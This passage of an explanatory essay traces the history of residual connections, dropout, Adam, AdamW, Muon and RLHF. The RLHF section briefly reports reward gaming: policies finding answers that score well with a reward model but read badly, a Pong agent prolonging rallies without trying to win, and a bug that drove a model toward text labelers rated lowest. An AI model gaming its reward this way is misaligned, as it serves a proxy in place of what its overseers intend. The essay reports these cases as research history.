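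ResNet looks closer to insight than to search. The team had a known problem and a specific argument for the remedy, and most of the published variants tested a design they had already chosen. But the evidence is weaker than for attention. The team mentioned "various plain/residual nets" without giving a count, and published the argument for the design together with the results. They did report one failure, a shortcut around a single layer that brought no observable advantage.

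### From skip connections to Highway Networks

Connections that skip layers are much older than ResNet. *Learning sets of filters* (Plaut and Hinton, 1987) already allowed them. A year later, Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock used them on a hard test problem, separating 194 points on two interlocking spirals. *Two Spirals*, a set of benchmark notes that Scott Fahlman maintained at Carnegie Mellon University, describes their network. It had three hidden layers of five units, and each unit received input from all earlier layers. With only 138 weights, it solved the problem in all three runs, after an average of about 20,000 passes through the data. Its shortcuts had learned weights, so they did not just copy their input.

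According to the encyclopedia entry *Vanishing gradient problem*, Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis formally identified why deep networks were so hard to train. The problem also affects recurrent networks, where 50 words have the same effect as 50 layers. In the newsletter article *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier writes that Hochreiter also proposed a remedy, a unit that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Since 1⁵⁰ = 1, the gradient along that loop doesn't shrink.

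Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this into the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network they described in a 1995 Munich technical report and a 1997 journal article. Its memory cells hold a value from step to step and add new information to it. Learned multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, control the flow of information. In 1999 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins proposed setting the gates at the start of training so that the cells would tend to remember. In all these versions the shortcut runs through time, from one word to the next, rather than from layer to layer.

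Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the idea to layers in May 2015, seven months before ResNet. Each layer in their design computes

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

where H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate. If x is 5, H(x) is 9 and the gate is at 0.1, the output is 0.9 + 4.5 = 5.4. The gates start nearly closed, so at first each layer mostly copies its input. For one network with 50 layers, the team's starting value put the gates at about 0.018. Each layer then passes on 98.2% of its input directly, and about 40% is left after 50 layers. That is far better than 0.5%, but the direct path still fades, which it doesn't in a ResNet.

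Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber described the link to the LSTM at the time, in a longer paper that July. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports that their first successful experiments used a block closely resembling an LSTM "unrolled in time", which they then simplified.

The team trained networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, they tried 100 random combinations of settings for each type of network, plain and highway. The best 100-layer highway network had a loss more than 100 times lower than that of a plain network of similar size. The search only tuned and tested a design they already had.

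The group said it aimed only to demonstrate that deeper networks could be trained without difficulty. Its results did not show that great depth improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its best result, an error of 7.54%, came from a 19-layer network, while a 32-layer network had an error of 8.80%. The deeper network had only about half as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show that depth hurts accuracy either.

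### Schmidhuber's claim

Schmidhuber has raised questions of credit for years. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment". He has also complained about the credit for backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients), convolutional networks, generative adversarial networks and attention. One participant in a Hacker News discussion, also titled *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), sympathizes most with the claim about residual learning and considers some of the others tenuous.

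His argument depends on defining a residual connection as one whose weight is 1.0, at least when training starts, rather than as any shortcut that skips layers. This definition includes the LSTM, Highway Networks and ResNet but excludes Lang and Witbrock's shortcuts. Under it, every qualifying work before ResNet comes from Hochreiter, Schmidhuber or their colleagues.

The formulas partly support him. The general form of a highway layer has separate gates for H(x) and x. With both fixed at 1, the output is H(x) + x, which is a residual block. In the reported experiments, however, the Highway team tied the gates so that they always added to 1. Tied gates can't both be 1, and the closest they come to a plain sum is one half each, a setting that gave He's team an error of 12.4%. ResNet is therefore a special case of the Highway team's general formula, but not of the networks the team reported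 training.

Two participants in the Hacker News discussion question the definition. imtringued points out that the weight has to be exactly 1 only if the number of layers is unlimited. A weight of 0.99 leaves 61% of the signal after 50 layers, which is plenty, but only 0.004% after 1,000. The writer Gwern Branwen replies that there are other ways to keep gradients under control. Lang and Witbrock raised the learning rate gradually, and their network trained without trouble. Branwen writes that a definition that leaves them out "seems carefully tailored to exclude all prior work".

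The objection is fair about the wording, because the gates in Highway Networks don't start at exactly 1 either. But a network with three hidden layers can't show whether a method works with 100. A weight close to 1 matters because of depth, so Schmidhuber has a technical reason to start the history with Hochreiter rather than with the first connection that skipped a layer.

### Simplicity and scale

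Even if ResNet is a special case of an earlier formula, it may still be the more important invention, as Kaiming He argues in the tutorial. A network with gates can represent everything that one with ungated shortcuts can, so it should do at least as well, but it did worse in his tests because it was harder to train. Gates also need their own weights. To compare networks of equal size, Srivastava and colleagues had to give their highway layers 50 units and their plain layers 71.

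Srivastava rejects the result about accuracy. In *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, published under the username flukeskywalker, he provides code that repeats the comparison with 110 layers. He says that design mistakes in the 2016 experiments led to false conclusions about gates. If he is right, ResNet's advantage over a well-tuned highway network is mostly that it is simpler and needs less computation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, also treat the two architectures as closely related. They derive both from the idea that successive layers refine one estimate, and they describe their own comparison as preliminary.

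ResNet's simplicity probably helped it spread. Within six months, its paper had more than 200 citations, and other people had implemented the network in several software libraries.

ResNet's supporters can also point to its demonstration at scale. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at extreme depths, such as more than 100 layers. This was true, and it mattered to anyone deciding whether to build such a network. The fact that a 100-layer network can learn handwritten digits doesn't show that 152 layers will recognise photographs better than 34. A university group could have run the experiment, though it would have been expensive. NVIDIA had donated K40 GPUs to the Swiss lab, and one K40 would have needed about four weeks at peak speed to train the largest ResNet once.

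### Three meanings of "origin"

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three events.

- **The first statement** is the earliest description of the idea and the reason for it. For a connection that preserves the gradient by copying, this is Hochreiter's thesis of 1991.
- **The first working version** is the earliest system in which the idea did its job. For recurrent networks this is the LSTM. For networks with many separate layers it is Highway Networks, in May 2015.
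- **The adopted version** is the one that other people went on to use. This is ResNet, in December 2015.

Teaching material often distinguishes between these events. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Residual networks*, present ResNet as a simplification of Highway Networks. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) traces the idea from the LSTM through Highway Networks to ResNet, and credits ResNet with changing how people design deep networks in practice. Research papers tend to start from the adopted version. *Auto-Compressing Networks* (2025), for example, treats short residual connections as the standard design and proposes replacing them with long ones from each layer to the output.

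Credit usually goes to the version of an idea that people adopt. In the Hacker News discussion, a former academic says that an idea tends to carry the name of whoever explained its importance, found its best use or made it popular. Language can also affect credit. Hochreiter wrote his thesis in German, and the same commenter notes that researchers generally cite a later English paper, although that paper names the thesis as its source.

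The choice of meaning also changes how hard the discovery looks. ResNet came 24 years after the first statement of the idea, but only seven months after the first working version with many layers. Researchers spent little of those 24 years looking for ResNet. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted recurrent networks to remember things for longer, and hardly anyone was then trying to train a network with 100 separate layers.

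### Testing Merton's view

The timing of residual connections fits the sociologist Robert Merton's view that most discoveries are, at least potentially, made independently by more than one person or group. Better starting weights and batch normalisation had only recently made it possible to train plain networks with tens of layers, which exposed the degradation problem. Two teams then published closely related remedies in the same year, and in July the Highway team mentioned a third design, also inspired by the LSTM.

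It is less clear that the two teams worked independently. He and colleagues call Highway Networks "concurrent" with their own work, but they cite both Highway papers and compare their results with them, so they knew of the design before they published. They say they started from degradation and from earlier uses of residuals in image search and in solving equations, while Srivastava and colleagues started from the LSTM. This difference suggests that the teams reached the design separately, but doesn't prove it. If He's team took the shortcut from Highway Networks and removed the gates, ResNet is an improvement on an earlier invention rather than a multiple discovery.

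The number of inventors also depends on how broadly one describes the invention. Between 1987 and 2015, at least four groups used connections that skip layers. Two of them built very deep networks in which each layer starts out close to copying its input. Only He's group reported training such networks with ungated shortcuts. Anyone compiling a list of multiple discoveries has to choose how broadly to describe each one, and broader descriptions make the list longer.

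Merton's idea that many discoveries made only once would have been made again independently, had the first not been published, is plausible for residual connections. The Highway team had already reduced a full LSTM block to one gate per layer, and removing that last gate was a small step. Someone else would probably have taken it within a year or two, but after ResNet appeared in December 2015, nobody had a reason to publish it again.

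## Dropout and the Adam optimizer

"Attention Is All You Need" used dropout, a method for reducing overfitting, and Adam, an optimizer, with little change from earlier papers. Each takes only a few lines of code, and University of Toronto researchers helped develop both. In 2025, the Adam paper won ICLR's Test of Time award, and the Montreal paper on attention was runner-up.

### Training a different network on every example

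A large network can usually fit a small set of training examples in many ways, and most of them work badly on new examples. One cause is co-adaptation, in which a unit (one of the numbers a layer computes) becomes useful only alongside a few particular other units. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed a simple way to break up such groups. Each time the network sees a training example, every unit between the input and the output has a 50% chance of being absent. (This is Nitish Srivastava, not the Srivastava of Highway Networks.)

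A layer of 800 units has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible subsets, so almost every example trains a different network, though all the networks share one set of weights. Averaging the predictions of many networks is a well-known way to reduce errors, but nobody could run this many. At test time, the Toronto team instead used a single network with every unit included, and halved the outgoing weights because twice as many units were active as during training.

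Suppose two units have outputs of 4 and 2, and each feeds a third unit through a weight of 1. The third unit receives 0, 2, 4 or 6, depending on which of the two are present, and the average is 3. With both units present and the weights halved, it also receives 2 + 1 = 3. In a deep network the match is only approximate, but the team found that halving the weights performed about as well as averaging many networks.

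### Two trials, seven years apart

In August 2016 a Reddit user asked Geoffrey Hinton whether dropout had begun with an "aha" moment. A Korean blog post, *제프리 힌튼* (2016), reproduces his answer, in which he counted three:

- In about 2004 Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be big because it learns a large collection of models. Hinton thought this would waste neurons, since each model would have to discover the same features. Then he realised that each model could be a different subset of the same neurons.
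- Soon afterwards he noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing. He guessed that the bank moved them around because fraud would require employees to cooperate. Removing random neurons should prevent "conspiracies" in the same way.
- In 2011 Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto about the purpose of sexual reproduction. Hinton understood him to say that it breaks up complex co-adaptations among genes, and recognised his own idea.

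Hinton had already tried the idea in 2004, "rather sloppily" by his own account. It seemed to work no better than keeping the squared weights small, a standard remedy for overfitting, so he forgot about it. After the talk, he and his graduate students tried harder, and it worked very well.

The 2012 paper supports parts of this account. It compares dropout to a theory of the role of sex in evolution that Papadimitriou had published with colleagues, and it thanks Neal for discussions. The stories about the bank and the first trial rest on Hinton's memory, though the failure of that trial makes him look careless, and people seldom invent such stories about themselves.

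Hinton didn't say what settings he used in 2004, but the later work shows how easily a quick test could have missed the benefit. For handwritten digits, the Toronto team started with a very high learning rate, capped the weights entering each unit and went through the training images 3,000 times. Dropout with a constant learning rate also beat ordinary training, but by less. Without dropout, one type of network made 88 to 103 errors on 10,000 test images, depending on the run, so a single comparison could have missed a small gain.

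False negatives like this one make any search longer. If one idea in 200 works, as in the earlier example, a test that detects only half of the good ideas raises the average search from 200 tests to 400. A program that keeps a change only when the score improves, as Autoresearch does, would also have discarded dropout in 2004. Hinton came back to it because he had a reason to believe in it besides the result, and because a talk on another subject happened to remind him of it.

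### What the students' experiments found

The team tested dropout on images, speech and news articles. In this table, the digit result without dropout is the best result others had published for an ordinary network. The remaining rows compare the team's own networks.

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.60% | 1.30% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
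| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs (ImageNet, 2010 contest data) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Topics of news articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Dropping a random 20% of the input pixels as well reduced the error on digits to about 1.10%. The gain on photographs was the most important, because without dropout the Toronto network would have done worse than the best earlier system, which had an error of 45.7%.

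These comparisons are somewhat biased towards dropout. For speech and images, the team tried many architectures and kept the one that did best with dropout, which may not have been the best without it. But this can't explain every gain. When Hinton and colleagues trained an existing type of network five times with dropout and five times without, the worst run with dropout made 83 errors and the best run without it made 88. Dropout also helped at almost every rate they tried. The search therefore improved the results, but dropout didn't need one particular setting to work.

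Dropout began as an analogy that gave Hinton reason to expect success years before he had a good result, so it belongs near the insight end of the scale even though the first trial failed. It is less clear why dropout works. Networks trained with it learned simpler, stroke-like features from the digits, as one would expect if units had stopped relying on one another. But the team also explained dropout as averaging over many networks, and these experiments don't show which effect matters more.

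### Hanson's noisy weights, and dropout in language models

In *2011*, a history of early computer vision contests, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) calls dropout a variant of the stochastic delta rule, which Stephen J. Hanson published in 1990. He objects that the paper on AlexNet, the Toronto network that used dropout and won the 2012 ImageNet contest, doesn't cite Hanson. The 2012 dropout paper doesn't cite Hanson either.

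Hanson's rule adds random noise to individual weights and adjusts the amount during training, while dropout removes whole units at a fixed rate. Hanson and Noah Frazier-Logue argued in 2018 that dropout is a special case of the older rule. As with ResNet, though, a special case can be the one people find useful. Judging by his own account, Hinton probably didn't know of Hanson's work. If so, this is a multiple discovery in the broad sense that both men trained networks with deliberate noise.

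Large language models now use dropout much less than early Transformers did. The original Transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, both used it. Google trained PaLM, a much larger model from 2022, without dropout and brought it back mainly for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets of examples. Dropout use probably fell because a model has little chance to memorise text it trains on only once or a few times, whereas the Toronto network trained on each digit 3,000 times. Companies that keep their training methods secret may still use dropout more widely.

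### How Adam combines three methods

Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published *Adam* in December 2014. They said openly in the paper which methods they were combining.

Momentum, the oldest, replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. This smooths out the noise from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples.

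AdaGrad, from 2011, gives each weight its own step size. It divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients for that weight. Weights that rarely receive a gradient, such as those for rare words, therefore take larger steps when they get one. But the sum never shrinks, so if the gradient stays constant, the 10,000th step is a hundredth the size of the first.

RMSProp fixes this by replacing the sum of squared gradients with a running average, in which older gradients count for less. Tijmen Tieleman and Hinton never published it as a paper, so Kingma and Ba cite lecture 6.5 of Hinton's 2012 online course.

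Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If gₜ is the gradient at step t and θₜ is the weight, the calculation is:

1. Average the gradients: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ.
2. Average the squared gradients: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².
3. Correct both for having started at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ).
4. Move the weight: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε).

The recommended settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero.

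The one-weight network from the first section had a weight of 1 and a gradient of −16. At Adam's first step, m₁ = 0.1 × (−16) = −1.6 and v₁ = 0.001 × 256 = 0.256. Both are far too small because each averages one observed value with a starting value of zero. The correction divides them by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives −16 and 256. The step is 0.001 × 16 / √256 = 0.001, and the weight becomes 1.001. A gradient of −0.16 would have produced the same step. Without the correction, the step would have been 1.6 / √0.256 ≈ 3.2 times as large.

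If the second gradient is +16, the corrected average of the gradients is 0.84 and that of their squares stays at 256, so the weight moves back by only 0.00005. Adam therefore takes full steps when successive gradients agree and very small ones when they conflict. Kingma and Ba called the first average divided by the square root of the second a signal-to-noise ratio.

### A new combination and its tests

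Adam clearly recombines existing ideas, and even the combination was only partly new. Alex Graves had used RMSProp with momentum in 2013, in the same paper as his handwriting network. He applied momentum after rescaling the gradient, while Adam averages the gradient first, and his version did not correct for the averages starting at zero. Kingma and Ba justified this correction with a short derivation of how far the averages fall below their true values. They then tested it over a broad range of settings and found that training often became unstable without it when β₂ was close to 1.

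Kingma and Ba's other experiments used small networks. Adam matched AdaGrad on film reviews, where most words are absent from any one review, and it beat the other simple methods on a network trained with dropout. On an image network, it was only slightly better than momentum with one step size for all weights. They noticed that the average of squared gradients in that network had shrunk almost to zero, so ε dominated the denominator of the update and the reason they gave for Adam's design hardly applied.

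Kingma and Ba combined known parts into a promising optimizer. They searched a dense grid of settings for each method in their experiments, but did not report how many other designs they had considered. Most of the testing happened after publication, when thousands of teams tried Adam on their own problems and established how widely it worked. BERT and GPT-3 were both trained with it. The paper had nearly 250,000 citations by July 2026, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026).

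### The proof that was wrong

Kingma and Ba also claimed to prove that Adam's average regret falls to zero as training continues on convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Regret is the difference between the total loss during training and the total loss of the best fixed weights. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, as Kingma and Ba acknowledged, so even a correct proof wouldn't have explained Adam's success with neural networks.

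The proof was wrong. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found that it relied on the effective step size never growing. In Adam it can grow, because the effect of a large gradient fades over time. They gave an example with a single weight between −1 and 1, whose gradient is C at every third step and −1 at the other two. If C is 3, the gradients add up to 1 over each cycle, so the weight should move down to −1.

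With momentum off and β₂ set to 0.1, Adam moves the weight the wrong way. Once the averages settle, the large gradient moves the weight down by about 1.05 times α, barely more than a normal step, because v has already risen. The two small gradients then move it up by 0.76 and 0.97 times α. The weight therefore rises overall and ends at +1, the worst possible value.

Nobody uses a β₂ near 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues constructed similar examples for ordinary settings. Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) reported a flaw in AMSGrad's proof and gave a new proof for special settings. In 2026 Heilman and Mohanty showed that Adam can fail for every choice of β₁ and β₂, even when all gradients have sizes between 1 and 3.

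People kept using Adam despite this, and it still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. The counterexamples show that no general guarantee exists, but not that Adam fails on the problems people have in practice. A decade of successful training runs was better evidence that Adam works on those problems than the proof was.

### AdamW

A different correction did change practice. Weight decay helps reduce overfitting by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Programmers usually implemented it by adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two methods are equivalent when all weights share a single step size, but not when Adam is used.

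The penalty adds λθ to the gradient, where λ sets the penalty's strength, and Adam divides that term by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that weights with large gradients therefore shrink less. If two weights are equal but their values of √v̂ are 10 and 0.1, the second shrinks 100 times as fast as the first. AdamW subtracts α × λ × θ after the division, so both shrink at the same rate.

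Loshchilov and Hutter, at the University of Freiburg, found that their correction to Adam, called AdamW, substantially improved its results on new examples. AdamW could compete with ordinary momentum on image classification, where Adam had usually done worse. Meta used AdamW to train Llama 2, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to train DeepSeek-V3. Loshchilov and Hutter found the correction by noticing that two supposedly identical formulas differ, which makes it one of the clearest examples of insight in this history. They needed experiments to show that the difference mattered, but they didn't need a search to find the formula.

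### Looking for an explanation ten years later

By the 2020s researchers knew that Adam trained language models much better than simpler methods did, but they disagreed about why. One proposal was that only the direction of each step mattered. A method called Signum takes the running average of the gradients, keeps only its sign, and moves every weight by the same amount. (Lion, an optimizer from an automated search, is a close relative.)

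Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, tested this by training more than 1,500 language models, using about 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. Their main comparison used Transformers with 160 million weights, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of text. Each run takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or just under an hour on an H100 at peak speed. They tuned each method separately, using 200 runs for Adam, 70 for Signum and 131 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights. Lower perplexity is better.

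| Method | Perplexity on unseen text |
|---|---:|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum | 23.23 |
| RMSProp, without momentum | 27.04 |
| SGD with momentum and a cap on the gradient's size | 37.76 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between plain SGD and Adam. This slightly overstates how well it does, because language model training normally caps gradients, and Signum closes 91% of the gap between SGD with capped gradients and Adam. The remaining gap matters because Adam needed only three quarters of the training to reach Signum's final perplexity. Adam had more tuning runs, but most of them beat the best Signum run, so extra tuning doesn't explain its lead.

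The table also supports Adam's original combination of momentum and RMSProp, which did much better than either alone. The correction for starting the moving averages at zero, Adam's most distinctive addition, helped early in training but made almost no difference to the final result.

Orvieto and Gower found that setting β₁ equal to β₂ worked almost as well as any other choice, which simplifies the formula. The two averages then amount to estimates of the gradient's mean, m, and variance, σ², and Adam's step becomes α × sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²). With no noise (σ = 0), this is a full Signum step. If σ is three times as large as m, the step is about a third of that size.

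This makes the signal-to-noise idea of 2014 more precise, so part of the original explanation has survived. But as Orvieto and Gower acknowledge, it doesn't explain why dividing one estimate by the other in this particular way works so well, so Adam's success was still not fully explained eleven years after the optimizer appeared.

### Muon

Muon was the first optimizer to replace Adam in much of large-scale language model training. Keller Jordan announced it online in October 2024 and explained it in a post on his website that December, rather than in a conference or journal paper.

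Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Muon adjusts the running average of the gradients so that all its main directions have roughly equal strength. According to the notes titled *Muon*, if the average is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, the step is approximately UVᵀ. Muon computes this step by repeatedly applying a polynomial to M, which is much faster than calculating U, Σ and V.

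A gradient matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), for example, has a strong direction, in which all four weights change together, and a direction a hundred times weaker, in which the diagonal weights change one way and the other two change the opposite way. Adam's first step would change all four weights equally and lose the weak direction entirely. Muon's step would have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both directions equal strength. Jordan speculated that weak directions matter for learning and that other optimizers neglect them.

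Jordan could build on theory by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had shown that Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer, reduces to the same kind of step without its memory of past gradients. Like dropout, the idea behind his optimizer had failed an early test in a slightly different form. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar method in 2022, but well-tuned SGD with momentum beat it in their tests. They applied momentum after equalising the directions, and Jordan found that applying it before worked better.

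Muon improved the speed record by 35% in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The next 12 records, set by seven different researchers, all used it too. Jordan blamed comparisons with badly tuned versions of AdamW for the many published optimizers that promised large gains and then disappeared. A contest helps prevent this because anyone who can make AdamW work better can take the record back. Muon drew on a theoretical lead, but Jordan also chose many details by experiment, including the polynomial's coefficients and which layers to leave to AdamW.

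Developers of large models soon began using Muon. NVIDIA, which now supports Muon in its training software, names the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the network because the model learns faster and more stably. DeepSeek keeps AdamW for several parts, including the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. It also rescales Muon's steps so that it can reuse its AdamW settings, so ten years of experience with Adam still shapes how people use Muon.

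Scaling up took further work. *Motif 3* (2026) had to divide the matrix calculations among many chips and stop attention scores from growing too large. Its first remedy for the scores shrank some weights almost to zero. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an improvement that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also use, which is to apply Muon to each attention head separately.

The explanation for Muon's success is still in doubt. Researchers have since built an optimizer that gives the directions random strengths instead of equal ones, and it matched Muon on a GPT-2 model. If that holds for larger models, equal strengths can't be the reason Muon works.

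## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies a training objective for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't define one with a formula. Attention, residual connections, dropout and Adam help a network do better at an objective that someone has already written down. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of RLHF in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

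### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they turned out. Training changes the program's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. A video game has a score that can serve as the reward. A good summary or a helpful answer has no such score, so RLHF estimates one from people's choices. For a language model, the method has three steps:

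1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of prompts.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to turn a prompt and an answer into a single number, which should be higher for the answers people prefer.
3. The language model, now acting as the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

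The reward model makes this affordable, because it can score millions of answers after learning from a few thousand human choices.

The second step needs a link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. A prediction of 73% costs 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if the person picks the other answer.

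The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy can find answers that score well but read badly. Most versions therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the new model writes the answer, ρ is the probability that the original model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write an answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3.

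### Older parts

Statisticians and psychologists had worked on paired comparisons for decades. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure preferences from such comparisons. Ernst Zermelo also studied what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula.

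The idea of learning a person's reward is more recent. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. It cleared about 66 lines in its third game, when most of the self-taught programs in the comparison were still playing at random. It never improved further, while the best self-taught program reached more than 580,000 lines after 3,000 games.

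Around 2011 and 2012, several groups replaced approval signals with comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had agents learn from people's preferences between whole runs of a task. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short segments, although a program simulated the human answers in their experiments. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues formalized preference-based reinforcement learning. The tasks were small, and both Akrour's and Wilson's groups relied on hand-coded features.

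### Backflips and Atari games

Paul Christiano wanted the method for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) recalls that he first wrote about the topic in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people evaluate an AI system's actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail for advanced systems, whose actions people could not judge unaided, and was more interested in how to fix that. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it wasn't.

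When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered a cheaper demonstration with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. DeepMind (2017) describes the project as a collaboration between three of its researchers and three at OpenAI.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to choose between two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. A choice typically took three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. With 5,500 choices per game, results on seven Atari games were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded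 any progress towards overtaking another car.

The team then chose a goal that had no ready-made reward. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. For comparison, Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote a reward formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip (*Learning from human preferences*).

The team ran its ablations with simulated choices:

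- Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever.
- Single frames were much less informative than clips. The team would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results.
- Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari.
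- Asking about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, which was meant to save labour, made results worse on some tasks.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic algorithm followed Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. Their main contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks at a reasonable price. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so a university could have afforded the experiment.

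### Three steps to InstructGPT

Christiano had hoped to finish a language version of the method in the first half of 2018, but he now says that his timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He recalls that Alec Radford helped him build an LSTM prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of the necessary infrastructure while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

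*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue stories cheerfully. After 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Summarization was harder, and even after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the researchers took this as a sign of trouble because they suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

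This experiment is relevant to Epoch AI's suggestion that RLHF would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. RLHF worked for style but gave misleading results for summaries. The model's size was not the only reason for those results, which Ziegler and colleagues blamed on the quality of the labels. When they chose the best of four summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their labelers less than half the time. They had also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as the model changed. In another run, a coding error reversed both the reward and the penalty, and while the team slept, the model learned to write fluent text of the kind labelers rated lowest.

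The next project changed the labelling more than the algorithm. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with this feedback, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain some, but not most, of the gain.

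Stiennon and colleagues also found that as a weaker penalty let the policy move further from the original model, people at first liked its summaries more, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The project took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion weights took about 320 GPU-days.

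*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers asked GPT-3 to do. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. Labelers preferred the version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

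Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used for GPT-3's original training. One H100 GPU running at peak speed would take about two months to do that much computation.

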